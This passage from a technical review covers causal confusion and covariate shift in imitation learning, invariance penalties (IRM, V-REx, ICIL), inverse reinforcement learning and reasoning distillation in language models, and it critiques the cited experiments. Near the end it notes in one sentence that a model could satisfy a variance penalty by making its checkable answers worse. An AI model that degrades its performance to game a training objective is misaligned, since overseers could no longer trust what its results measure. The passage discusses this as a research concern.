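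They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its perplexity on held-out data from 0.99 to 0.83 (lower is better), but it also cut the distance the car drove from 269 to 145 and raised the number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the subset search in invariant causal prediction but uses experiments instead of environments. They train one network that works with any subset of the features, then try out different subsets in the task and keep the features that lead to high returns. Alternatively, they ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. The trial runs took only tens of episodes in the two control tasks. Like the subset search, the remedy depends on having separate, meaningful features. When they used a random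 rotation to mix the features of one task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Is it really a problem of causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that this failure is a form of *covariate shift*, meaning that the agent sees a different distribution of inputs in use than in training. De Haan and colleagues' experiments record all the earlier states and actions that link the nuisance feature to the expert's choice, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, cloning would learn the right action for each one, including "pedestrian ahead, light off." On this view, cloning fails because the training data include too few examples of rare combinations, or because the model cannot represent the expert's policy.

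They distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** The model can represent the expert's policy, so more data and a flexible enough model will fix the problem.
- **"Goldilocks":** The model can't represent the expert, but no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. Cloning's extra cost can grow as $TC\epsilon$. With a simulator, one can estimate which states the learner visits and give more weight to demonstrations from those states, which brings the growth down to $T\epsilon$ if the estimates are accurate.
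- **Hard:** The model can't represent the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Avoiding growth of $T^2\epsilon$ then requires further access to the expert.

Spencer and colleagues found that common benchmarks belong to the easy level. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 500 on CartPole, the same as the expert, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,487. Its weakest result was on Ant, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186. They also repeated experiments from earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', that had reported poor results for cloning. With stronger optimization and different models, cloning did reasonably well.

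This weakens the benchmark evidence for causal confusion, but it applies less to driving, where Spencer and colleagues agree that the braking failure is common. They also concede that if a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the expert's actions, cloning can fail even with unlimited data. Agents that see only part of their situation often face this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies such agents and describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

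The question is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It notes that, apart from asking the expert during use, which is expensive, each case has needed its own fix. It also describes a shortcut that more data would not remove, because copying an input reproduces part of the training target exactly.

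### Which failure can an invariance penalty reach?

A driving example shows the difference between the two. Suppose a driver should be braking half the time, and the policy gets a camera signal for whether to brake that is correct 90% of the time. The driver's current action matches the previous one 95% of the time in the city and 99% on the motorway, and the camera's errors are independent of whether the actions match.

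Cloning on the pooled data follows the previous action whenever the two cues conflict, which gives 97% accuracy on the driver's data. In use, the policy repeats its first action forever and is right about half the time. IRM rejects the previous action because its reliability differs between the city and the motorway, and relies on the camera. That gives 90% accuracy both in training and in use. (This is the two-bit problem from earlier with different numbers. With squared loss, IRM-v1 would keep some weight on the previous action, but too little to change which action the policy picks.)

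If drivers changed their actions equally often in both places, the data would contain no evidence against copying. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses a lack of natural variation by choosing the system's starting state. The method uses these chosen starting states to find features to hide from the policy, without asking the expert or observing rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues applied it to CartPole and a simulated robot arm.

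The example also assumes that the camera works equally well wherever the car goes. If a mistake takes the car off the road and the camera shows only trees, the driver's data don't show what to do, and no penalty computed on those data can add that information. Invariance can reduce this kind of drift only by preventing some of the mistakes that start it.

In theory, ERM and IRM should reach the same solution in Spencer and colleagues' main case, where the policy observes everything relevant and the data cover every combination. IRM has an advantage in the driving example because the driver sees pedestrians that the camera misses. The driver's view is then a hidden variable, and the previous action carries information about it. Invariance should therefore help most when the expert sees something the policy doesn't, which is the case that Spencer and colleagues concede.

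### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* tries to address both failures using only recorded demonstrations from several environments. Its method, ICIL, assumes that each observation combines features that determine the expert's action with noise specific to the environment. It also assumes that these features behave the same way in every environment and that no hidden variable influences the expert.

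To deal with misleading cues, ICIL builds on Zhang and colleagues' method for Block MDPs. It keeps the shared encoder, the separate encoder for each environment, the dynamics models and the adversarial classifier. The policy uses only the shared features, and training also makes these as independent as possible of the environment-specific ones.

To deal with drift, ICIL adds an *energy* function, trained beforehand, that gives low values to observations like the expert's and high values to others. Training penalizes the policy if the learned dynamics predict that its action will lead to a high-energy observation. This penalty covers only one step, and only from states in the demonstrations. It also relies on the learned dynamics being accurate for actions the expert didn't take.

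The control experiments used Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander and the Atari game BeamRider. In the first three, the observation included extra copies of three state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The test multiplier was a random number between −1 and 1. In BeamRider, the training images were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right and the test images were upright, so the test view lay between the two training views. The agents acted in the test environments, so these experiments measure the effects of drift as well as misleading cues. ICIL outperformed all other methods over ten runs, but the paper gives these results only as curves.

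The comparison included four existing imitation methods with the IRM-v1 penalty added. The penalty used each method's own imitation loss as the risk, such as cross-entropy for cloning. It generally did not improve performance and made training less stable. Theory gives a reason to expect no improvement in the three tasks with copied variables. The observation still contained the original variables, which fully determined the expert's action, so IRM had no clear advantage over ordinary training.

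The medical experiment used intensive-care records, with 2,000 patients in each of three environments. The task was to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The researchers added 20 artificial variables that matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.8 in the test environment. The table gives the share of test decisions that matched the doctor's.

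| Method | Without IRM-v1 | With IRM-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL, which favors sparse implied rewards | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE, which matches the expert's states and actions | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM, which models the expert's states | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | not tested |

The 78.3% for cloning is surprisingly high. If the 20 variables were independent and took the opposite value whenever they didn't match, a simple vote among them would be over 99% accurate in training and over 99% wrong in the test. Either cloning hardly used these variables or they were less misleading than that. Either way, the experiment is a weak test of whether IRM-v1 removes a strong shortcut. It also doesn't test for drift, because the model predicts from recorded patient states and its decisions never affect a patient.

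Zhang and colleagues' imitation experiment has the same limitation. They trained an expert to control Cheetah, a simulated running robot, filmed the robot from two camera angles, and trained policies to predict the expert's actions from the images. On images from a third angle, every method's prediction error grew during training, but much more slowly with their invariant representation than with training on one angle or on the pooled data. The experiment measured how well the policies predicted the expert's actions, not how well the robot ran.

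### Learning what the expert wants

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system infers a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy to maximize it, instead of copying actions. The agent can then practise in a simulator and learn to recover from its own mistakes, so errors are less likely to compound. But the inferred reward can still depend on spurious cues.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the IRM-v1 penalty to the reward, treating each expert as an environment. They assume that all the experts perform the same task well but have different personal preferences. In the simplest version, a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its total learned reward. The penalty for expert $e$ then becomes

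$$\big(\mathbb{E}^e[r] - \mathbb{E}^{\text{model}}[r]\big)^2,$$

the squared difference between the average reward of that expert's demonstrations and that of the model's own trajectories. Since the second average is the same for all experts, the penalty is zero only if every expert's demonstrations earn the same average reward. In this model, equal rewards also mean equal risks, so a solution with zero IRM-v1 penalty satisfies V-REx's condition too. This makes sense if the experts are about equally good, but a careless expert's demonstrations would earn as much as everyone else's.

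In a small grid world, experts took three routes from one corner to the opposite one, and most of the demonstrations followed the same route. Ordinary training overfitted to these demonstrations, while the penalized version found a reward that accounted for the different routes. That reward should be more useful if an obstacle later blocks the most common route.

For five simulated robots, the researchers used an adversarial method in which a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. They applied the IRM-v1 penalty to the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which suits the penalty better than return does. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) had already proposed a regularizer of this kind.

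After learning the reward, they trained new policies on it in simulators with altered body mass, joint limits, motor strength or friction. The penalty improved the true return for all three adversarial methods they tried, most clearly on Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid. When they varied how much the body mass changed, the penalty helped on three of the five robots and did no harm on the other two.

This is better evidence for IRM-v1 than the 2020 reinforcement learning studies, because here the penalty is the proposed method and the agents act in changed conditions. However, the researchers tried five penalty strengths, including zero, and reported the three that performed best for each robot, which favors their method. The results also varied widely between runs. On Ant with altered body mass, one unpenalized baseline averaged a return of 581 with a standard deviation of 1,049. The demonstrations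 came from trained policies with random noise added to some actions, so the experiment did not test real differences in preferences.

### When a model's text becomes its input

A language model writing an answer is in much the same position as an imitating agent. In ordinary fine-tuning, it learns to predict each next word of a reference text, given the correct words so far. When it writes its own answer, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

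In June 2026, Cheng et al. tested invariance in *reasoning distillation*, which trains a small model on a larger one's step-by-step solutions. They had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem in four fields (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, and treated the fields as environments. Their method, Invariant Gradient Alignment (IGA), computes the variance $V$ of each parameter's gradient across the four fields and multiplies the average gradient by $e^{-V/2}$. If all four gradients are 1, the update is unchanged. Gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 have the same average but a variance of 4, so IGA shrinks the update to 14% of its size. IRM's condition instead concerns the best classifier on top of the features.

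The researchers trained the small model, LLaMA-2-7B, only on GPT-4.5's solutions, but tested it on solutions it wrote itself. For each problem, it wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers checked the final answer. The table gives accuracy on new kinds of problems, averaged over three seeds.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | IRM | V-REx | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
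| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| ReClor | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 82.1% |
| MATH, new subjects | 58.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 71.6% |

Cheng et al. report that IRM scored 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but it's unclear whether they used IRM-v1. They describe applying the penalty to the parameters that fine-tuning adds, whereas IRM-v1 applies it to a dummy scalar on the output.

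Without the gradient mask, simply averaging the gradients from the four fields gave 75.1% accuracy on ARB. This should be nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, which scored 65.1%. The paper does not explain the ten-point gap, which is larger than both IRM's gain and the 4.3 points that the mask adds. The way the problems were grouped in training may therefore have mattered more than any invariance method. Accuracy on final answers also doesn't measure whether the model got better at recovering from its own errors, and training gave it no practice at doing so.

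Two other 2026 papers apply the invariance idea to language models. One of them, *Learning from Mistakes*, trains a model on incorrect solutions. Its IRM analysis concerns the loss on those recorded solutions, not on text the model generates, so it does not address how errors build up in the model's own reasoning.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the problem of acting, because its objective concerns rewards for open-ended generation. Its environments are different ways of expressing the same request. It starts from V-REx's penalty on differences in risk between environments. Some versions have answers that a program can check, while others depend on less reliable judgments of quality. A model could satisfy an ordinary variance penalty by making its checkable answers worse. The paper instead uses the checkable versions as fixed anchors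 and pulls the model's behavior on the open-ended versions toward them.
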